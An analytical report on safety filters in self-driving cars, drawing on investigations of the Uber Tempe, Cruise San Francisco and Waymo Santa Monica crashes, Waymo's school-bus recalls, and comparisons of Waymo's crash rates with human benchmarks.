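Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued for end-to-end learning in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, which predates Waymo's post. Kendall objects to the hand-built interfaces between the parts of older systems. The man who walked into the road in Pek's recording was looking at his phone. If the perception system had passed on only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner could not have used that clue. A network trained as a whole can learn to use it. Agarwal accepts this argument, and GM's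 design passes learned descriptions of the scene to the planner alongside the list of objects.

Kendall also argues that learned driving copes better with places and situations that nobody has written rules for. Wayve had driven in over 500 cities that year, and showed journalists a Nissan in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Its cars slow down in fog, and at corners where the view is blocked they edge forward until they can see. Kendall calls this emergent behaviour. Earlier filters had to impose this sort of caution by calculation.

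Another argument against filters is that a better driver needs fewer corrections. Herrtwich, who favours a filter, agrees that interventions fall as the learned model improves. In the earlier example, the fleet's filters made about 36 needless interventions for each unsafe plan. If the planner became ten times safer and the filter stayed the same, there would be about 360 for each. At some point, the needless braking might do more harm than the filter prevents. But one of the remaining unsafe plans could kill a pedestrian, so the ratio alone cannot justify removing the filter and is a better argument for making it more accurate.

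Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz of Mobileye object that a system trained to imitate human drivers learns their common mistakes. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, so a network trained to predict the most likely human movement will tend to do the same. Urmson made a similar point in 2024 and predicted that developers of end-to-end systems would have to keep adding patches. The objection is strong against pure imitation but weaker if developers also train with rewards for correct driving, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give as the remedy used in language models.

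They also present a theorem about sensors, based on a small artificial problem in which radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. A jointly trained network soon learns to use the easy sensors. After that, it learns much about the camera only from the rare cases in which those sensors fail. If they fail once in 1,000 cases, learning to use the camera takes on the order of 1,000 times as long as it would if the camera were trained alone. Training each sensor's system separately avoids the delay. The theorem shows one way joint training can fail, but it represents camera images as a handful of plus and minus ones, which are very different from real images, and it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

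The two sides are closer than these arguments suggest. Waymo's model allows training signals to pass through the whole network, which is the central idea of end-to-end learning. One of Mobileye's several redundant components is a network that outputs control commands directly. Kendall says developers cannot "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and he wants an architecture that is safe by design and still learns end to end. He also favours radar and lidar for driverless cars, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone.

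The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to put a separate, partly hand-written check around the learned driver. Kendall says such hybrids can combine the worst of both approaches, or simply add cost and complexity. Agarwal thinks guardrails around an end-to-end model make it safer but leave it hard to inspect and validate. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, says end-to-end systems rule out the traditional method of verifying each part and then the whole. Kendall does not explain what would replace that method in Wayve's design, so the promise of safety by design is hard to assess.

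### What the companies disclose

In these accounts, none of the companies reports a measured rate of interventions, the share that were false, or the number of dangers the filter missed, which are figures Guan and colleagues asked for. Herrtwich came closest when he told DVN that the classical stack filters "perhaps 2 per cent" of what the learned model produces, and that this should fall to 0.2% a few versions later.

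He called his figure an assumption, in reply to an interviewer who had suggested an error rate of 40%, and he didn't say what it was a percentage of. If he meant 2% of trajectories, and the model proposes ten a second, the filter acts every five seconds on average. If he meant 2% of trips, it acts on one trip in 50. In Pek's 21-minute drive, 1.6% of checks failed and more than half of those failures were false alarms, so a filter that rejects about 2% could be useful or a nuisance.

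Even a measured intervention rate would be ambiguous on its own. A filter may seldom act because the planner is very good, or because the filter misses the same pedestrians the planner does. Zoox publishes more of its method than most developers and combines the risks from software, vehicle and operations into one estimate of miles per collision, injury or death. But The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company gives neither its target nor its current result. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the method is the company's own and not an independent certification.

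The public knows of two false interventions by Zoox vehicles because motorcycles ran into the cars. Zoox reported in a recall filing that on 24 April 2024, a test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, another test vehicle braked after wrongly predicting a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records two injuries.

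Zoox updated the software in both its test cars and its driverless robotaxis by November 2024. It told the regulator that the risk was too small to count as a defect, but filed a voluntary recall in March 2025. In the filing, Zoox attributes the braking to its automated driving software but doesn't specify whether the planner or the collision check triggered it. Both crashes became public through a federal order that requires companies to report collisions, but not unnecessary braking that doesn't lead to one.

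## What crash and incident investigations found

Companies seldom publish what their filters did, but after a serious crash investigators can obtain the recordings. Two US federal bodies conduct most of these investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, without assigning blame. NHTSA looks for safety defects, and its investigations can lead to a recall, which for a driverless fleet can be just a software update.

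### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

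| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the ADS classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and travelling along the next lane by turns |
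| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

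The ADS never classified her as a pedestrian. That need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid bicycles and unknown objects too. The greater problem was that each time the ADS changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Software needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so the ADS treated her as a new, stationary object after each change. If a classification lasted long enough for the ADS to measure movement, it also assumed a typical goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The ADS therefore predicted that she would either stay still or move with the traffic, while she was walking across it.

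At 44 mph, with a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 34 metres to stop. The Volvo was that far from the point of impact about 1.8 seconds before the crash, almost four seconds after the ADS first detected the pedestrian. At that moment the ADS still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. By the time it placed her partly in the Volvo's lane, the car was too close to stop in time.

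The ADS then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber called this delay action suppression, and defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, although no alarm sounded. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

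If the danger remained after the second had passed, the ADS braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would avoid the collision. If braking that hard would only reduce the impact speed, Uber had designed the ADS to sound an alert and slow gently instead.

The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. If it had begun an emergency stop 1.2 seconds before impact, again with a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 27 mph, which people are much more likely to survive. Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough to achieve this, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. With that limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left.

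A separate filter that relied on the same object list and forecasts would have had little basis for braking until 1.5 seconds before impact. A filter that tracked the woman's position without classifying her could have braked much earlier, because lidar had detected her for over five seconds and her sideways movement could be measured. A worst-case filter would also have stopped the car. But it would have braked for almost anyone in the next lane, including every cyclist the car overtook, because stopping from 44 mph takes just over three seconds and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 4.7 metres in that time.

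Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but these were off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The NTSB concluded that turning them off without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving. It also changed the ADS to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

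The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators, and listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. In a safety filter's terms, the operator was the backup controller. The filter's most important assumption was that she was ready to act, but nothing in the car checked whether she was. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car and rarely reviewed its recordings of operators at work.

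### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco moments after a human-driven Nissan had knocked her into its path. Both vehicles had just set off from a red light, side by side, towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned a report on the crash and its aftermath from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and another on the technical causes from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

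| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's. The Cruise car is doing 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
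| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. The car is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent crash |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
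| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

When Cruise released the findings, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably struck her" after the Nissan launched her into its lane. Koopman disputes this using Exponent's own analysis, which found that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. With the 0.3-second latency and 7 m/s² braking used in earlier examples, the car would still have hit her at about 7 mph, but that would have been far less dangerous than an impact at 18.6 mph. Avoiding her would have required a shorter latency or harder braking, such as 9 m/s².

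The collision checker, the part of this system that most resembles a safety filter, predicted the crash too late for the car to stop before hitting the woman. The car was then about 3.5 metres from her and needed over 5 metres to stop, even with brakes that responded instantly. The ADS sent its commands 0.16 seconds later, and the car braked hard only after it had hit her.

Koopman's main criticism concerns the seconds before the impact. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its learned prediction model correctly forecast that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the car's own forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the ADS did not account for that possibility. The car also kept its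 speed after the Nissan hit her in full view of its camera. Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel's investigators that tracking a pedestrian through such an event was unrealistic, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

A filter could hardly have predicted how the pedestrian would move after the Nissan hit her. The worst-case methods assume that a pedestrian walks or runs, and a person thrown by a car can move much faster. But the Cruise car didn't need to predict where she would land. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was almost three seconds from the point of impact and could have stopped in about a third of the distance. A rule that made it brake whenever it detected a collision nearby would have been enough, and such collisions are so rare that the rule would seldom cause a needless stop.

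#### The second movement

The worst part of the crash, the dragging, began after the car had stopped. The car was programmed to seek a minimal risk condition after a collision, meaning a stable stopped state, though not necessarily the one with the least risk. The collision detection software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

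The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the car had waited for the staff, they could have told it to stay where it was. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably struck and then disappeared.

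Some of the safeguards worked. The ADS made the emergency stop because it detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user, even though it had lost track of the woman. Later, one wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The ADS detected the abnormal motion and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Neither safeguard required the software to recognise a person, which is an argument for simple physical checks.

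In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and told NHTSA that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA had opened its investigation into a broader question, whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. The car took avoiding action in all five collisions. Cruise had gone out of business by then, and NHTSA closed the investigation without answering its original question.

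The public nearly had a much less complete account of this crash, because investigators depend heavily on the company whose car they are investigating. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's briefings that day. Cruise played or tried to play a full video for officials, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof of an intent to deceive.

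### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went round its front and hurried across the road. The large SUV in front of that vehicle had hidden her until then. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

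The pedestrian had come from the car's left, so she was almost clear of it when it hit her. NHTSA initially described her running from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB, which has seen video from the car and a school camera, describes a queue at a stop sign.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

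#### The attentive human

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses this model, called NIEON because it represents a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. Researchers fitted the model's response times to data on human drivers. Waymo runs the model with three manoeuvres (braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right) and counts the one with the best outcome.

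This is a demanding standard in some ways. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver is always attentive, and that a person must choose which way to swerve without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where the driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo requires its ADS to do at least as well as the model across groups of test scenarios, though not in every scenario. Some parts of the model rely on expert judgement.

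The model covers only urgent responses to another person's surprising action. It starts when the emergency does, so it tests how quickly the driver reacts but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. If the car and the model driver both braked at 7 m/s², a delay of only 0.3 seconds would be enough for the model driver to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph.

A small difference in approach speed would have mattered as much. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 253 (17² − 6²). A car travelling at 15 mph needs a reduction of only 225 to stop, so with the same brakes and the same warning distance, a Waymo at that speed would have stopped before reaching her. A model driver who approached at about 14 mph would have hit her no harder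 than the Waymo did at 17. A slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out, so this comparison of speeds does not establish what would have happened that morning.

The car hit the girl in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Its speed of 17 mph was well within the limit there, but above the limit of the zone it had left about two seconds earlier.

Philip Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have avoided a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, asked Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The criticism seems right about the limits of Waymo's comparison. It is less clear whether typical careful drivers would have gone slower than 17 mph on that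 street, and nobody has published measurements of their speeds.

In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the people nearby, who included other children and a crossing guard. The agency also asks how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. So far, NTSB appears to have published only a preliminary account, from March 2026, which gives no probable cause.

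A filter that acts only after it detects someone could have done little more than this car did. The remedy would have been a filter that limited the car's speed beside the queue because a child might be hidden there, as some of the methods for blocked views do. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph would have added only about 1.8 seconds over 100 metres.

The car also handled the aftermath better than Cruise's had. It stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA is examining this response too, but the response included the human check missing in San Francisco.

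### School buses in Austin, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, or to stay stopped, for school buses with their red lights flashing, although no one was hurt in the incidents that have become public.

The first federal investigation followed a video from Atlanta, Georgia. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo that came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus close to children getting off, and turned left around the bus. When it opened the investigation, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. Cameras on the school district's buses in Austin recorded more such incidents.

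| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys new driving software widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent software fix |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
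| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin stops for a bus, then passes it on a remote worker's advice |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such trouble until the September software changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was stopped or stopping for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

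When it filed the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It also pointed out that the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing a bus. However, the cars would have had little warning of a child who ran out from in front of the bus. Waymo said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

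#### The wrong answer on 12 January

The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after the fix was in place and had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

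The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total that passed the bus to six.

Remote assistance suits slow problems like this one, but it also let one person decide that the car could proceed, and that person was wrong. The NTSB has not yet said why. The agent may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or simply made a mistake, and each would need a different remedy.

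A collision filter would not have intervened in any of these incidents unless someone was in the car's way. A rule-based filter could have helped if it had latched, as Simplex filters can. Once the car had stopped for a bus, the filter would have held it there until its own sensors confirmed that the stop arms were in or the bus had driven off. A remote worker's "No" alone would not have released the car while its cameras still showed a possible stop arm. This would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus, but two remote workers could deal with that more safely than one. If Waymo's validation layer, which checks traffic law, was already in use, it did not stop these cars, perhaps because it relied on the same mistaken description of the bus.

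#### Did the recall work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

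In its recall query, NHTSA is examining both whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. The fix may have corrected the fault described in the recall while other faults, such as the wrong answer on 12 January, caused the later incidents. In that case, the recall would still have been too narrow.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation and decide to issue a ticket. NHTSA has kept its total confidential, so outsiders can't check whether incidents have become rarer.

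On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles had been recalled, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As with the school buses, the vehicles had trouble staying stopped when the road ahead might look clear.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Investigations like these are the best evidence of how a particular failure happened, but poor evidence about which rule would be best overall. The Tempe crash alone cannot settle whether Uber should have removed the one-second wait before braking. A crash report can show what harm the wait did that night, but not how many times it had stopped the car from braking violently for a shadow with another vehicle close behind. To compare that harm with the benefit, Uber would have had to count its false interventions,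 and an investigator would have had to examine ordinary drives as well as the fatal one.

The cases are also an unusual sample. Investigators study crashes that injure someone and violations that a camera happens to record. Austin's buses had cameras that photographed passing vehicles, so a city without such cameras could have just as many violations and report none. When a filter brakes in time for a pedestrian, usually no one investigates. NHTSA counted over a thousand conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, but the public has a second-by-second account of only one.

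The cases also don't show how the cars compare with human drivers. The five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January appear to have been ordinary cars, and the Waymo was the first to stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

Austin's 19 violations are therefore hard to interpret. They would mean a failure rate of about one in 53 if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses there, but about one in 5,300 if they had met 100,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, and no answer appears to be public.

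## What fleet crash rates show for pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, which allows a comparison with human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 84% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since updated the total on its safety site to 271.3 million miles through June 2026, driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

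| Road user | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo doesn't give separate confidence intervals for each type of road user. The intervals in the table come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard way to account for chance in rare events, to the counts. This calculation takes the expected number as exact, so the intervals don't include any error in the benchmark.

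The pedestrian figure is one injury crash in about 39 million miles, versus one in about 3 million for human drivers. The seven crashes presumably include the girl hit in Santa Monica. Because the totals are cumulative, they change slowly, so the newest miles are a better test of recent performance. Waymo reported 76 fewer pedestrian crashes than expected in its March edition and 87 fewer in its June edition. That implies about one new pedestrian crash in three months, when about a dozen were expected from the benchmark. Cyclists apparently had no new crashes, when about eight were expected.

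The injury counts include injuries as minor as a bruise. The site's figures imply about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, but the site doesn't break these down by road user. It counts a crash as serious only if Waymo has obtained a police report that classifies it as serious, and some reports may arrive late or never.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

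Waymo bases the expected numbers on crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, divided by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for neighbourhood. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same split. Waymo does this with small map cells instead of two zones.

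The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that is in a crash. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's record with the number of crashes would understate the human crash rate by over 40%. The distinction matters less for pedestrian crashes, since most involve one vehicle.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report every injury crash it knows of. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo's correction for this amounts to dividing the human crash count by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The 32% is a national figure for injury crashes of all kinds. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities, and it could also depend on whether the injured person was a driver or a cyclist and how badly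 they were hurt.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's method would count that crash, although Miami is not yet one of the five areas covered. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that many of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026 involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Counting every crash avoids arguments about blame and keeps Waymo's crash rates comparable with those of human drivers. But to match police records, Waymo counts only crashes involving physical contact with its vehicle, so a cyclist who swerved to avoid a Waymo and fell without touching it would not appear.

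Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust the human benchmark for the hours its cars drive because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. It is the right standard for judging whether replacing today's driving reduces injuries, but it is lenient if the question is whether the cars drive as well as a careful person. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for its model of an attentive driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

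### What outside researchers find

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper that Kusano and other Waymo researchers published in 2025, applied the same method when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, a fifth of the later total. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all significantly rarer than the human benchmark, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

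Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They went through federal reports on driverless and test vehicles and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to human drivers' total. Over 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The counts for people outside the car were very small.

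| Road user | Waymo's crashes | Expected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

All three intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. So this study supports the claim that Waymo crashes less overall but can't confirm the claim about pedestrians or cyclists. Its cyclist result also fits poorly with Waymo's own, since a reduction of 86% is a ratio of 0.14, well below the bottom of the study's interval for cyclists.

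The main reason seems to be that the benchmarks differ. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' police data give 0.05 cyclist crashes of any severity. For all injury crashes, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as theirs in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which the correction for unreported crashes explains. In San Francisco it is over five times as high (6.71 against 1.27 per million miles), probably because of geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive, many of them in the dense centre.

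Applying each benchmark to Waymo's latest counts gives a rough idea of how much depends on the choice.

| Benchmark | Pedestrian crashes expected | Reduction | Cyclist crashes expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 93 | 93% | 65 | 86% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% | 44 | 80% |
| Teoh and colleagues' human rates | 23 | 69% | 14 | 34% |

The comparison in the last row is unfavorable to Waymo because it leaves out unreported human crashes and counts a mile in a quiet suburb the same as a mile in central San Francisco, where there are far more people to hit. The pedestrian reduction is still statistically significant, with an interval of 37% to 88%, but the cyclist reduction is not, since its interval runs from 70% fewer crashes to 25% more. The cyclist result therefore depends heavily on the San Francisco adjustment. That adjustment is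 right in principle, and Waymo publishes the map-cell data that an outside researcher would need to check how large it should be.

Empty robotaxis can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries, because a pedestrian's injury counts whether or not the car has a passenger. They do affect comparisons of crash severity, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes were unoccupied, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven crashes.

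Cars driving without passengers add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could cancel some of the benefit. On Waymo's figures, pedestrian injuries would rise only if its cars drove more than about 13 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. A trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride is different because it replaces little or no driving.

The same data offer a partial check on false interventions, because if Waymo's cars often braked for nothing, other drivers should rear-end them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo counted 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, against 169 expected. This 48% reduction is far smaller than the one for pedestrians. Jang reports that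 in the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the automated vehicle about eight times as often as the reverse. Needless braking may well cause some of these crashes, but not enough to push the total above the human level.

Critics cited by Quartz point out that the cars use only mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are few, and that most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. Even outside studies of crash rates rely on Waymo's mileage figures, which the researchers cannot check. Teoh and Kidd also worked with Waymo researchers on a good-practice checklist for such studies. This collaboration is normal in a small field, and their less favorable cyclist figure suggests that it did not determine their result. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who also helped write the checklist, says in Waymo's June post that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

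### What the totals can settle about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. A simple calculation shows how close it is. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

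upper bound = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 271.3 million miles it gives 1.1 per 100 million miles. NHTSA put the US rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so a spotless record would only just show that Waymo's rate was lower.

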